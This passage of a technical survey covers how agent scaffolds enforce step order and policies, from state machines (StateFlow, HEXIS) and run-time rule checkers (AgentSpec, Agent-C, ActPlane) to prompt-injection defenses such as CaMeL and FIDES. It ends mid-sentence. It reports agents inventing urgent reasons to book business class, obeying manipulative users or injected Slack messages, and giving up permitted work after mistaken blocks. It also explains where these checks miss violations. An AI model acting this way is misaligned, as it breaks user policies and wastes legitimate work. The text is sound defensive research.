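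The developers of Agentless argued that many tasks don't need an agent that chooses its own steps, and their fixed pipeline matched or beat such agents on SWE-bench at the time. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still cites Agentless as showing that a fixed pipeline is more effective than dynamic planning for fixing bugs. That conclusion is too general to draw from older models. Newer models such as Kimi K3 solve nearly all of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in mini-swe-agent, which lets the model choose each step, so a fixed pipeline could improve little on their results.

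The argument is stronger where the correct order is known and never changes. *Agentic AI for Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) describes a system for simulating debris flows that must run several programs in sequence, each using the previous one's output. An agent that chose its own steps would have to rediscover this sequence in every run and could get it wrong, so the system runs the programs from code and uses models only to prepare the input and process the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends starting with a predefined workflow and letting an agent choose the steps only if the task requires it.

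### StateFlow

Most tasks need more flexibility than a pipeline allows, because steps fail and the agent has to recover. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, proposed running such tasks as state machines. Their definition has six parts:

- S is the set of states, each representing a stage of the work.
- s₀ is the initial state.
- F is the set of final states.
- Γ is the set of all possible messages, including prompts, model responses and tool results.
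- Ω is a set of output functions. Each one reads the history of messages, written Γ*, and adds a message to it by calling the model, running a tool or inserting a fixed prompt.
- δ is the transition function, δ: S × Γ* → S, which picks the next state from the current state and the history.

The algorithm is short:

1. Put the task in the history and enter s₀.
2. Run the current state's output functions in order, adding each result to the history.
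3. Apply δ to find the next state.
4. Stop if that state is final or the run has reached its maximum number of transitions. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

(The printed pseudocode never increases its transition counter, but the text makes the limit's purpose clear.)

The main example uses InterCode SQL, a benchmark of 1,034 questions that an agent answers by querying a database. In a worked example from the benchmark's ReAct prompt, the agent must find the names and grades of high-school students. It guesses that the table is called `high_schoolers`, gets an error, and only then lists the tables. Wu and colleagues reversed this order. In the Init state, their scaffold lists the tables without calling the model. In Observe, the model looks up the columns of the relevant tables, and in Solve it writes a query. In Verify, it checks whether the result answers the question and, if so, submits it.

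Any command that fails in these later states sends the agent to Error, where the model is told to explore the tables. From there, a successful table lookup leads to Solve, and a successful query leads to Verify. The scaffold detects these outcomes by matching text in the commands and their results. The model's commands influence which state comes next, but the model doesn't have to remember which state it is in.

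### The same workflow as text and as code

Wu and colleagues also rewrote the ReAct prompt to follow their improved workflow, which lets readers compare describing an order of steps with enforcing it.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Cost | GPT-4 Turbo | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct prompt | 50.7% | $17.70 | 60.2% | $147 |
| Workflow written into the prompt | 57.7% | $18.10 | 57.9% | $141 |
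| Workflow run as a state machine | 63.7% | $3.82 | 69.3% | $36 |

The written workflow helped the weaker model but not the stronger one, while the state machine helped both. However, the state machine changed the prompts as well as the order of steps. The original ReAct prompt, which the model received at every call, had 2,043 tokens and contained four complete example runs. The state machine's longest instruction had about 400 tokens and covered a single state, with only parts of the examples. The shorter prompts account for most of the cost difference and could also have helped the model attend to the relevant text.

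A further test suggests that shorter prompts don't explain the gain in accuracy. When Wu and colleagues removed the Observe state, the prompts were still short, but GPT-3.5 scored 57.8%, almost the same as with the written workflow. The Solve instruction still told the model to look up a table if necessary, so much of the benefit seems to have come from making it do so before it wrote a query. Removing Error reduced the score to 58.8%. Removing Verify reduced it only to 62.3%, a drop that could be due to chance.

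WorldBuilder013 and Li (2026), in *HEXIS*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They had Claude Fable 5.1 turn four "skills", documents that explain how to do a type of task, into state machines. Four smaller models, among them Qwen3.8-27B, then carried out the tasks. The models did better with the state machine than with the document in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16.2 percentage points on average. When they received the same machine as text to follow, success fell by 16.8 points, roughly the whole gain. Even in this comparison, the models' context differed, because a running machine gives the model only the inputs each state needs, whereas a free agent also reads its full history.

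The gains ranged from 31 to 38 points on advanced mathematics questions, but were at most 4 points, or two tasks out of 51, on data analysis, where free agents already solved 78% to 86% of the tasks.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, isolated the effect of giving the agent a record of task state. In their test, a user gives the agent a project plan, such as the steps of a purchase, then asks for steps out of order, cancels one and mentions finished ones again. The agent has to carry out each eligible step exactly once, and one mistake fails the episode. Qwen3-235B, without step-by-step reasoning, succeeded in 38% of ten-step episodes when it had only the conversation, and in 55% when the context included an accurate checklist. With an explicit directive at each turn, such as a statement that a step was already done, it succeeded in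 84%. Adding code that refused forbidden steps raised this to 98%. The gap between 84% and 98% depends partly on the scoring, which can count a booking code quoted in a refusal as a booking.

The checklist had less effect than one might expect because the model could read it correctly and still not follow it. In one episode, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The model's output noted that the checklist marked the step as done, but the agent then booked the certificate again.

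Reasoning narrowed the gap, with the same model scoring 80% from the conversation alone and 95% with enforcement. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, completed all 32 of its episodes from the conversation alone when it could reason and the instructions said to perform each step only once. A strong model may therefore need little help ordering the steps of a short, clearly specified project. Neither study ran the leading models of late 2026 on these tasks or tested projects that last for days.

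### When the model chooses the transition

Text matching works for database errors, but not for questions such as whether a customer has given a valid reason, so many state machines let a model choose some transitions. Code still limits the model to transitions that the graph permits.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHERPA*, combined both methods in hierarchical state machines, whose states can contain smaller machines. To count the metal objects in a described scene, for example, a model first classifies the question and then lists the matching objects, and ordinary code counts them. The state machines did better than direct prompting in 12 of 15 combinations of model and task. Averaged over all five models, the gain was 6.6 points for naming the classes in a software design, a task with an established procedure. It was 2.4 points for writing code and 1.1 for questions about scenes.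 (Chen and colleagues give higher averages for the last two tasks, 3.25 and 2.56, but these leave out the models that didn't improve.)

The larger general-purpose models improved in only three of six cases, and the smaller ones in all six. More capable models may need less structure, but the state machines may also have suited the smaller models better because Chen and colleagues used those models to develop them.

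*Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) describes a customer-service system for online sellers in which the procedure is written as indented text and a model chooses every next step. The code stops the run if an action repeats more than twice, but it doesn't check that the chosen step follows from the last one. In simulated conversations, GPT-3.5 chose the correct step 56.5% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 97.8%. Conversations averaged between five and six steps, so if errors were independent, even GPT-4o-mini would make at least one error in about one conversation in nine. Errors probably cluster, which would make the share lower.

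*PolicyGuide* (2026) uses both a model and code to track the agent's position in a policy. At each turn, the model walks through a graph of the policy, cites evidence that each condition holds, and stops at the first condition that doesn't hold. Code then stores that position so the agent can't lose its place between turns, although the model may still misjudge a condition.

### Tests before commits as a state graph

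The rule that the full test suite must have passed since the last edit needs only three working states:

```
              tests failed
          ┌──────────────────┐
          ▼                  │
START ─► EDIT ───────────► TEST ─── tests passed ──► COMMIT ─► END
          ▲                                            │
          └──────────────── more to do ────────────────┘
```

The model can change files only in EDIT, and it chooses when to leave. In TEST the scaffold runs the suite and reads the result, so the agent can no longer omit the tests by mistake. The commit tool is available only in COMMIT. The agent's position in the graph replaces the true-or-false variable in the earlier version of this check. As before, a general shell in EDIT would let the agent commit from there.

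A developer can check such a graph before any agent runs. To verify that action A always comes before action B, the HEXIS compiler deletes every state that performs A and checks whether a state that performs B is still reachable from the start. Deleting TEST here leaves the agent unable to get past EDIT, so it can't commit without having run the tests.

However, this check can miss violations of the full rule. Suppose the developer adds a DOCUMENT state between TEST and COMMIT, in which the model updates the project's documentation files. Every route to COMMIT still passes through TEST, but the agent now commits files that it changed after the tests. To catch this, the developer must repeat the check from every state in which the model can change a file. COMMIT is reachable from DOCUMENT even with TEST deleted, which reveals the violation.

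*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar graph for engineering simulations. The agent writes the operations for one step of a plan and tries them on a temporary copy of the simulation model. If a check fails, the agent moves to a refinement state and then back to verification. The main copy is updated only after a step passes. The system passed 16 of 18 runs on six benchmark problems. Part of its verification is less strict than a test suite, though, because the agent itself judges from images of the model whether, for instance, a load points in the right direction.

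### Cases the graph's author did not foresee

The main objection to fixing the order of steps in advance is that the scaffold's designer can't anticipate everything. *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (2026) presents a predefined workflow for developing medical imaging models and acknowledges this limitation. Its agent cannot add a stage, or return to the research literature when an experiment produces an unexpected result.

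A graph can also be wrong about the steps it does contain. In the project-plan experiments, where a model had compiled the graph from the user's instructions, the graph mistakenly blocked 35 of the 68 steps that Qwen3-235B wrongly left out under enforcement. Rewording the user's requests lowered success under enforcement from 100% to 78%, because the scaffold matched some requests to the wrong step. Zhang and colleagues also tried a benchmark in which the agent has to recognise from free text that an action is due, and enforcing the scaffold's judgement there reduced a smaller model's score from 63% to 55%.

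One response is to give the decisions back to the model. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an agent that proposes improvements to industrial recommender systems. It originally followed a coded sequence of reading, checking and repair, but new research papers and new business systems often required another branch in the code. So the developers let the model choose what to read and what to repair, and kept permissions, budgets and output checks in code. The agent then sometimes kept reading without settling on a proposal, or reopened a broad investigation after a minor review comment. The developers therefore restored one fixed sequence, in which the agent must first submit a complete proposal and then address only the issue that prevents its approval.

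Another response is to let the graph grow, which HEXIS does between runs. If the record of a run contains an operation that the state machine lacks, the compiler adds a state for it, and keeps the change only if the new state machine still reproduces every previously accepted run. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose graph was extended during a run. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to find out which objects activate a device. Its graph had four states: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer. In the critical test, the device's rule changed without warning after several successes, and none of the four states covered this.

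A second, smaller model monitored the run and scored the strength of the evidence for a rule change from 0 to 10. At a score of 6 or more, the scaffold added a state for investigating the change and notified the agent. In the hardest version, with 50 runs per design, the agent with no graph was right in 70% of runs, the one with the fixed graph in 68% and the one with the extendable graph in 90%.

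Despite its low score, the fixed graph helped in runs where the agent saw evidence of the new rule. The agent answered correctly in 94% of those runs, compared with 73% without a graph. But its systematic testing also triggered the rule change more often, and in 28% of all runs it submitted the old answer immediately after the change, before seeing any such evidence. With the extendable graph, this happened in 6% of runs. The experiment doesn't show whether the new state or the notification that came with it caused this difference.

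It also answers only part of the objection, because Alderete and colleagues had written the additional states in advance. The scaffold determined when to add a state, but it couldn't create one for a situation they had not considered. A fixed graph with all the extra states from the start might have worked just as well, but they didn't test one. Adding an appropriate state also didn't always help. When the machine responded only 70% of the time, the monitor usually detected the problem, yet the agent with the extendable graph was right in 73% of runs, compared with 77% for the agent with no graph.

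## How rules are checked while the agent runs

With run-time rules, the model chooses its own steps, and code checks each proposed action against a list of rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The rules describe only the actions that need a check, whereas a state graph has to contain every step the agent may take.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language for such rules, whose three parts they call trigger, check and enforce. Their first example is an agent with access to a bank account. The user asks it to send $100 to Bob. If Bob is the user's son, the transfer is routine, but the agent might pick a different Bob. The core of the rule is:

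```
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The rule works in three steps:

1. The model proposes the action `Transfer`. This matches the trigger, so AgentSpec interrupts the agent loop before any money moves.
2. AgentSpec runs `is_to_family_member`, a Python function that returns true or false. A rule can list several conditions, and it applies only if all of them hold.
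3. If the recipient is not a family member, AgentSpec asks the user, and the transfer goes ahead only with the user's approval. If the recipient is a family member, it goes ahead at once.

The check describes the case that needs intervention, so it is easy to write backwards. Without the exclamation mark, this rule would flag every transfer to a relative and allow all others.

A trigger can also be a change in the environment, such as a car detecting a pedestrian, or the agent's attempt to finish the task. The developer can choose among four responses:

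- **Ask the user** (`user_inspection`). The user allows the action or ends the run.
- **Have the model re-examine** (`llm_self_examine`). The model receives a notice that its action breaks the rule, and plans another one.
- **Substitute an action** (`invoke_action`). AgentSpec carries out an action that the developer specified in advance.
- **Stop** (`stop`). The run ends.

None of these lets the original action go ahead automatically, though after a re-examination the model decides what to do instead.

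Wang and colleagues first tested the language on code, using RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of 750 risky programming requests, with 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper reports a rate above 90%, which fits these counts if we exclude two categories where the agent's programs didn't contain the requested fault. The rules also flagged harmless code. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and allowed about one in six to run.

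The household-robot tests included instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. The rules stopped all of them, but the agent's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the driving tests, the rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios. Checking a condition took one to three milliseconds in the code and household tests. The perfect scores are less surprising because Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from detailed descriptions of the risks and took the driving rules from an earlier system built for the same scenarios.

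The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of blocked actions that were risky, and recall the share of risky actions that were blocked. But the paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules caught, which would be recall. So it is unclear whether the rules' errors were mostly missed hazards or mostly blocked safe tasks.

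The rules sometimes missed unsafe actions and sometimes blocked safe ones. One rule did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Another, meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids, banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a plant. In the code tests, o1 tended to protect only the files named in its examples.

### Rules that depend on history

The rule about testing before committing depends on the history of the run. In logical notation, it is

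∀t [commit(t) → ∃s < t (passed(s) ∧ ¬∃u (s < u < t ∧ edit(u)))]

Suppose a rule lets an agent commit code only if the full test suite has passed since the last edit. A check that receives only the commit cannot enforce this rule, because it also needs a record of earlier test runs and edits.

AgentSpec's conditions can read the record of the run, so a developer could program this rule in Python. But the language itself has no words for "before" or "since". Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that developers must therefore reprogram each such rule for every application, and that the resulting code is hard to audit.

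Rules about history are common in real projects. For *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,116 statements from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents. They classified 64% of the statements as policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on an action. The rest were descriptions, for example of the project's architecture. A computer system could observe compliance with 83% of the policies. For 38% of all policies, it would have to inspect the contents of files, and for 29%, a single event, such as one command, would be enough. The other 16% depended on several events, and 81% of the projects had at least one policy of this type.

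### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C for rules about order. Its language includes the predicates Before and After. One of their examples comes from a shop's customer-service policy, which requires the agent to identify a customer before it does anything else. Let P be the tool that retrieves an order's details and Q the tool that looks up a customer by email address. The rule Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) means

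∀t [P(t) ∧ φ₁ → ∃s < t (Q(s) ∧ φ₂)]

Here φ₁ is always true, so the rule covers every order. φ₂ requires that the lookup found a customer and that the order exists and belongs to that customer. Some of these facts don't appear in the record of tool calls, so Agent-C reads them from the shop's database through functions that the tool's developer supplies.

With a model whose token probabilities are accessible, Agent-C enforces the rules while the model writes a tool call:

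1. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes only that argument and has the model write it again.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C reads the relevant facts from the database and adds the call to a copy of the run's record.
3. It translates the record and the rules into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together.
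4. If they can, the scaffold runs the call. If they can't, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name and the model tries again.
5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C puts an error message in the context instead.

Step 3 checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. This matters for rules that require the agent to do something later. If an agent must close every file it opens, the record does not satisfy that rule while a file is open, but the agent can still comply by closing the file.

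Commercial providers generally don't give access to all token probabilities, so for their models Agent-C checks each whole call and asks the model again if the call breaks a rule. This is less efficient. With Qwen3-8B, which can run either way, the agent completed 42.1% of the retail tasks with token-level control and 36.5% with repeated requests.

The main tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with a written policy. These are the results for the 115 retail tasks:

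| Agent | Followed the policy | Completed the task within the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

The smaller model gained far more than the two leading models of 2025. On the 50 airline tasks, Agent-C again reached 100% compliance, but Qwen3-32B completed slightly fewer tasks with it than with AgentSpec (35.8% versus 38.7%). Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec's designers might have written better ones.

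Agent-C made the largest difference when simulated users tried to get the agent to break the policy. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C followed the policy 23.5% of the time and did the harmful thing the user wanted 29.4% of the time. With Agent-C, it always followed the policy.

The 100% figures follow from the design, because Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally satisfies the formal rules. The experiments therefore mainly show how many tasks the agent can still complete. The proof assumes that the formulas express the policy correctly and that no other program changes the database unnoticed. Rules that require user consent are another weak point. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records the user's approval, but the agent calls this tool itself, so the check seems to depend on the model calling it only after the user has agreed.

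### Tool calls and system events

AgentSpec and Agent-C check tool calls, so they miss indirect effects, such as those of a script that the agent runs.

ActPlane therefore places its checks in the operating system's kernel, the core program that starts every process and carries out every file operation. Zheng and colleagues give a version of the testing rule for a project in the Go programming language. For the date parser, a Python project, it would look like this:

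```
source AGENT = exec "codex"
rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run pytest, then commit."
```

The first line puts a label on Codex. Any process Codex starts inherits the label, and so does any file a labelled process writes. If a labelled process runs `git commit` and `pytest` has not succeeded since the last change to a Python file, ActPlane ends the process and the agent receives the text after `because`. A developer can replace `kill` with `block`, which refuses an operation before it happens, or with `notify`, which only sends the message.

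ActPlane lets the agent write rules for itself, because the agent has usually read the repository and knows which command runs the tests. The agent can add rules but can't weaken any that were in place before it started. Enforcement slowed the test workloads by 1.9% to 8.4%.

Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with other checks on 38 rules from 15 projects. For each rule, a model produced five recordings of realistic coding work, two showing compliance and three showing a violation. An agent based on Qwen3.6-27B continued from each recording for up to five steps with one of the checks in place. A model then judged the outcome. A violation counted as resolved only if the check detected it and the agent then complied.

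| Check | Correct outcomes, of 190 | Violations missed or not corrected, of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly blocked, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that allows or blocks each tool call | 48.4% | 70 | 28 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 45.3% | 76 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data flow between tool calls | 48.9% | 73 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 87 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 28 | 18 |

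A system that never intervened would be right in all 76 compliant runs and score 40%, so the three checks on tool calls did little better than no check. But the benchmark favours ActPlane, because two of the three violations of each rule were indirect, and all the systems performed about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane again came first, with 77.4%, when DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced Qwen.

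A kernel check can't interpret the meaning of a message or detect changes made inside a separate online service. If an agent sends Bob a bank transfer, the check can detect the network connection but not whether Bob is a relative. Rules about a tool's arguments should therefore be checked where the agent calls the tool, while rules about files and processes are better enforced in the operating system.

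### Explaining a block

The explanations accounted for most of ActPlane's lead. Without them, the system still detected 75% of the violations, close to the full version's 77%. But the agent received only a generic refusal and went on to comply in 31% of the detected cases, compared with 98% when it received an explanation.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in agents that follow company procedures. In its example, a travel manual requires the agent to check the distance of a trip before booking it. An agent that learns only that its booking was refused may keep proposing the same booking. Rules that only prohibit actions have another gap, because an agent that never books anything doesn't break them. In unguarded runs, agents often booked nothing or invented an urgent reason to book business class.

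The MENTOR system enforces duties, such as making a successful booking before the run ends, as well as prohibitions. It represents a run as a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment determines the results. It calculates in advance which calls would break a rule now or make a later violation unavoidable, and which would help fulfil an unfulfilled duty. When it blocks a call, it suggests one that would help. It also stops the agent from declaring the task finished while a duty is unfulfilled. If the model's token probabilities are accessible, MENTOR can mask forbidden calls and make helpful ones more likely.

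Explanations can also make a wrong rule more harmful. With the same enforcement engine, ActPlane wrongly blocked 18 compliant runs when it gave explanations and only one when it didn't. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference. The likely reason is that an agent tends to carry on after an unexplained refusal but abandons permitted work when it gets a clear but mistaken explanation.

### From a written rule to code

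A deterministic check enforces its code exactly, including any mistakes made in translating the written rule into code. That translation usually requires information that the rule doesn't contain. Of the policies that a system could observe in Zheng and colleagues' survey, 74% depended on outside context. Most of these needed a fact about the project, such as which command runs the full test suite. Others needed a fact about the current task, such as whether the user had given permission. Among policies about several events, 95% depended on outside context.

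A model can supply much of this context. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translated all 607 policies that ActPlane could enforce, at about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt to compile. But compiling shows only that a rule is valid code. In the 190-run comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rules, and ActPlane failed to resolve a quarter of the violations and blocked almost a quarter of the compliant runs.

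The Python rule above shows how this can happen. It would probably accept a `pytest` run that covers only one test file, although the policy requires the full suite. It tracks changes only to Python files, so the agent could change a data file after the tests and still commit. If the project runs its tests with `python -m pytest`, the rule might not recognise the test runs and would then stop every commit.

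Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured such errors in customer-service policies. A model with 26 billion parameters turned each written clause into rules about the available tools. The retail policy told the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, and the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past the first step. In a test with no checks on the model's output, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

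NOMOS finds these faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. For example, it removes the authentication tools from the rule that depends on them. This comparison can't detect a rule that runs but misstates the policy. A telecom policy told the agent to verify that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model's rule refused payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the policy allowed them. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying earlier conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

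After these repairs, they measured violations with separate, hand-written rules. Without enforcement, 66.3% of the agent's changes to the airline database broke the policy, compared with 2.6% with enforcement. For retail, the figure was 30.8% without enforcement and 6.9% with it. Most of the remaining retail violations concerned clauses that the model had never turned into rules. These results are more informative than a system's score of 100% against the rules it enforces.

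However, the airline figures depend on how one reads the policy. It requires the user's confirmation before each change, but doesn't make clear whether one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. If it can, the violation rate without enforcement was 36.8%, not 66.3%. Enforcing the policy in code requires settling such questions in advance rather than when they come up.

People also make errors when translating policies into rules. The airline policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but lets customers upgrade the cabin. The compiled rule blocked both, and so did the hand-written rule that Yu and colleagues used to check it. They noticed the error only because a model had reviewed the refusals against the full policy.

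Researchers have tried several ways to test the translation of a policy into formal rules before using it. MENTOR has one model write the rules and another write example runs with a verdict on each, and code then checks for disagreements between the rules and the verdicts. Anand and colleagues say agreement is some evidence of a correct translation but not proof. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system that compares the translated rules with the original clauses to find requirements that the rules miss and rules that have no basis in the policy.

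A developer can instead skip the translation and have a model read the policy and the conversation before each change. In Yu and colleagues' tests, task success was about the same as with the compiled rules, but conversations took 74% longer. When a weaker model did the checking, task success fell well below that of the compiled rules. Strong models also made obvious mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline for cancellation.

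### False blocks

A rule that blocks permitted work can make an agent useless, though studies of enforcement tend to emphasise violations prevented. ActPlane wrongly blocked 18 compliant runs, and Zheng and colleagues traced 17 of these errors to rules that were too broad. In a separate test on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes but intervened in 16% of the tasks the agent had completed safely without it. Revising the rules raised detection in the 190-run comparison from 77% to 95%. However, Zheng and colleagues reran only the recordings in which the old rules had failed, so nobody knows whether the new rules blocked more compliant runs.

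False blocks also arise when the facts that justify an action are missing from the record. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to recorded agent runs, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules would have fired in 70.1% of successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of ordinary runs and in 79.2% of ordinary banking runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules in effect banned these actions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had approved the recipient in ordinary prose, which the rule didn't check. In another, a rule against repeating the same call more than three times, meant to catch agents stuck in a loop, fired on an agent that was rereading a list as it worked.

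Fixing a rule can increase the number of false blocks. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a simulated Slack workspace contained messages with an attacker's instructions. One rule never fired because it checked for an argument that the tool didn't have. The corrected rule allowed a change only if the user had named its target. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 runs to none, but the agent's success on legitimate tasks dropped from 57.1% to 14.3%, because many of those tasks involved people or channels that the agent had to find by reading.

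Blocking an agent's actions doesn't always lower its performance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) argues that some forbidden actions silently damage the data a task depends on, so blocking them keeps the task achievable. Yu and colleagues report that its four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. Their own rules changed success from 39.2% to 47.6% on airline tasks and from 52.4% to 50.2% on retail tasks, though both differences could be due to chance. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested similar checks on the same family of benchmarks and found no significant effect.

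## How scaffolds separate trusted plans from untrusted data

In Yu and colleagues' Slack test, the attacker's messages could steer the agent because they were in the same context as the user's request, and nothing in a context reliably separates the user's words from a stranger's. Emails, web pages and files pose the same problem. Security researchers call it prompt injection when text that the agent was only meant to read changes what the agent does.

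Developers can train models to ignore such text, or run classifiers to detect it, but these are soft constraints. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) cites a study in which attackers got past more than a dozen defences of this kind.

Checking each action isn't enough either, because an allowed action can use the wrong data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. Paying is the correct action, but if someone has tampered with the account number on the invoice, the money goes to the wrong account.

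*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that only allows or blocks the agent's use of a tool. Information-flow control follows the data instead. The scaffold labels each value, for instance with where it came from and who may read it, and passes the label on to anything computed from that value. It can then base its decision on where an account number came from, for example, as well as on the name of the tool.

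### CaMeL

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) summarises this "dual-LLM pattern", a privileged model has access to tools but never receives untrusted data, and a quarantined model processes untrusted data but has no tools. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds labels to this division. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

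1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It works from the request and the tool descriptions alone, before the agent has read any emails or files.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results in variables, and the privileged model never receives their contents.
3. When the program needs something from ordinary prose, such as a client's name in an email, it calls the quarantined model, which returns a value in a set format.
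4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

Suppose Emma asks the agent to send Bob a summary of Monday's meeting notes. The notes are in a file that Emma, Bob and Carol can all read and edit. The privileged model might write this program:

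```
notes   = read_file("Monday meeting")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise", notes)
address = find_contact("Bob")
send_email(address, summary)
```

The interpreter would then attach labels like these:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `"Monday meeting"`, `"Bob"` | Emma's request (trusted) | Anyone |
| `notes` | Shared file (untrusted) | Emma, Bob, Carol |
| `summary` | Shared file, through the quarantined model (untrusted) | Emma, Bob, Carol |
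| `address` | Emma's request and her address book (trusted) | Emma |

Suppose also that the policy for `send_email` requires the address to come from trusted sources and the recipient to be a permitted reader of the message. Both conditions hold, so the email goes out. If Emma had named Dana as the recipient, the interpreter would have blocked the email because Dana has no access to the file.

The policy matters more if Bob's address isn't in Emma's address book. Nikolaou and colleagues show a plan in which the quarantined model extracts the address from the messages in a channel. Every step is correct, but anyone who can post in the channel can influence the address. Splitting the work between two models doesn't prevent this, because untrusted text can still change the value of a variable. A policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the email, but it does so even when the address is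 correct, because the label records only where the address came from.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's branches runs but can't add a new one. In the notation p(y | c; θ), the notes cannot affect the plan because they are never part of the privileged model's context c. This protection works through the context, as an instruction does, but it is a hard constraint because the scaffold withholds the untrusted text instead of asking the model to ignore it.

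The guarantee depends on the user, the privileged model and the tools being trustworthy. It doesn't cover cases where the privileged model misinterprets the request and writes the wrong program. The data is less well protected than the plan because, as Girrens and Wang point out, protecting it requires a correct and complete policy for each tool, which somebody has to write. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) add that CaMeL's label tracking has not been proved sound, and they show that it can miss some flows.

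The guarantee also does not carry over from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others, each protected by CaMeL. If the first agent includes text from a file in its request, the next agent treats that text as part of its user's instructions. Their remedy is to send data through a separate channel and withhold its contents from the receiving agent's privileged model.

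A scaffold can also check the whole plan in advance, because the plan exists before the first tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the disconnection step, perhaps after hours of analysis. CaMeLoT translates the program into a state machine and searches it for a path that breaks the policy, much as the HEXIS compiler does with its graphs. If it finds one, it sends a description of the path to the privileged model, which repairs the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the search finite, so it may reject some safe plans.

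### FIDES

FIDES, which Zheng and colleagues compared with ActPlane, keeps the ordinary agent loop instead of fixing a plan in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed it at Microsoft. Each label has two parts. Integrity, I, is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and confidentiality is the set R of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result has the label

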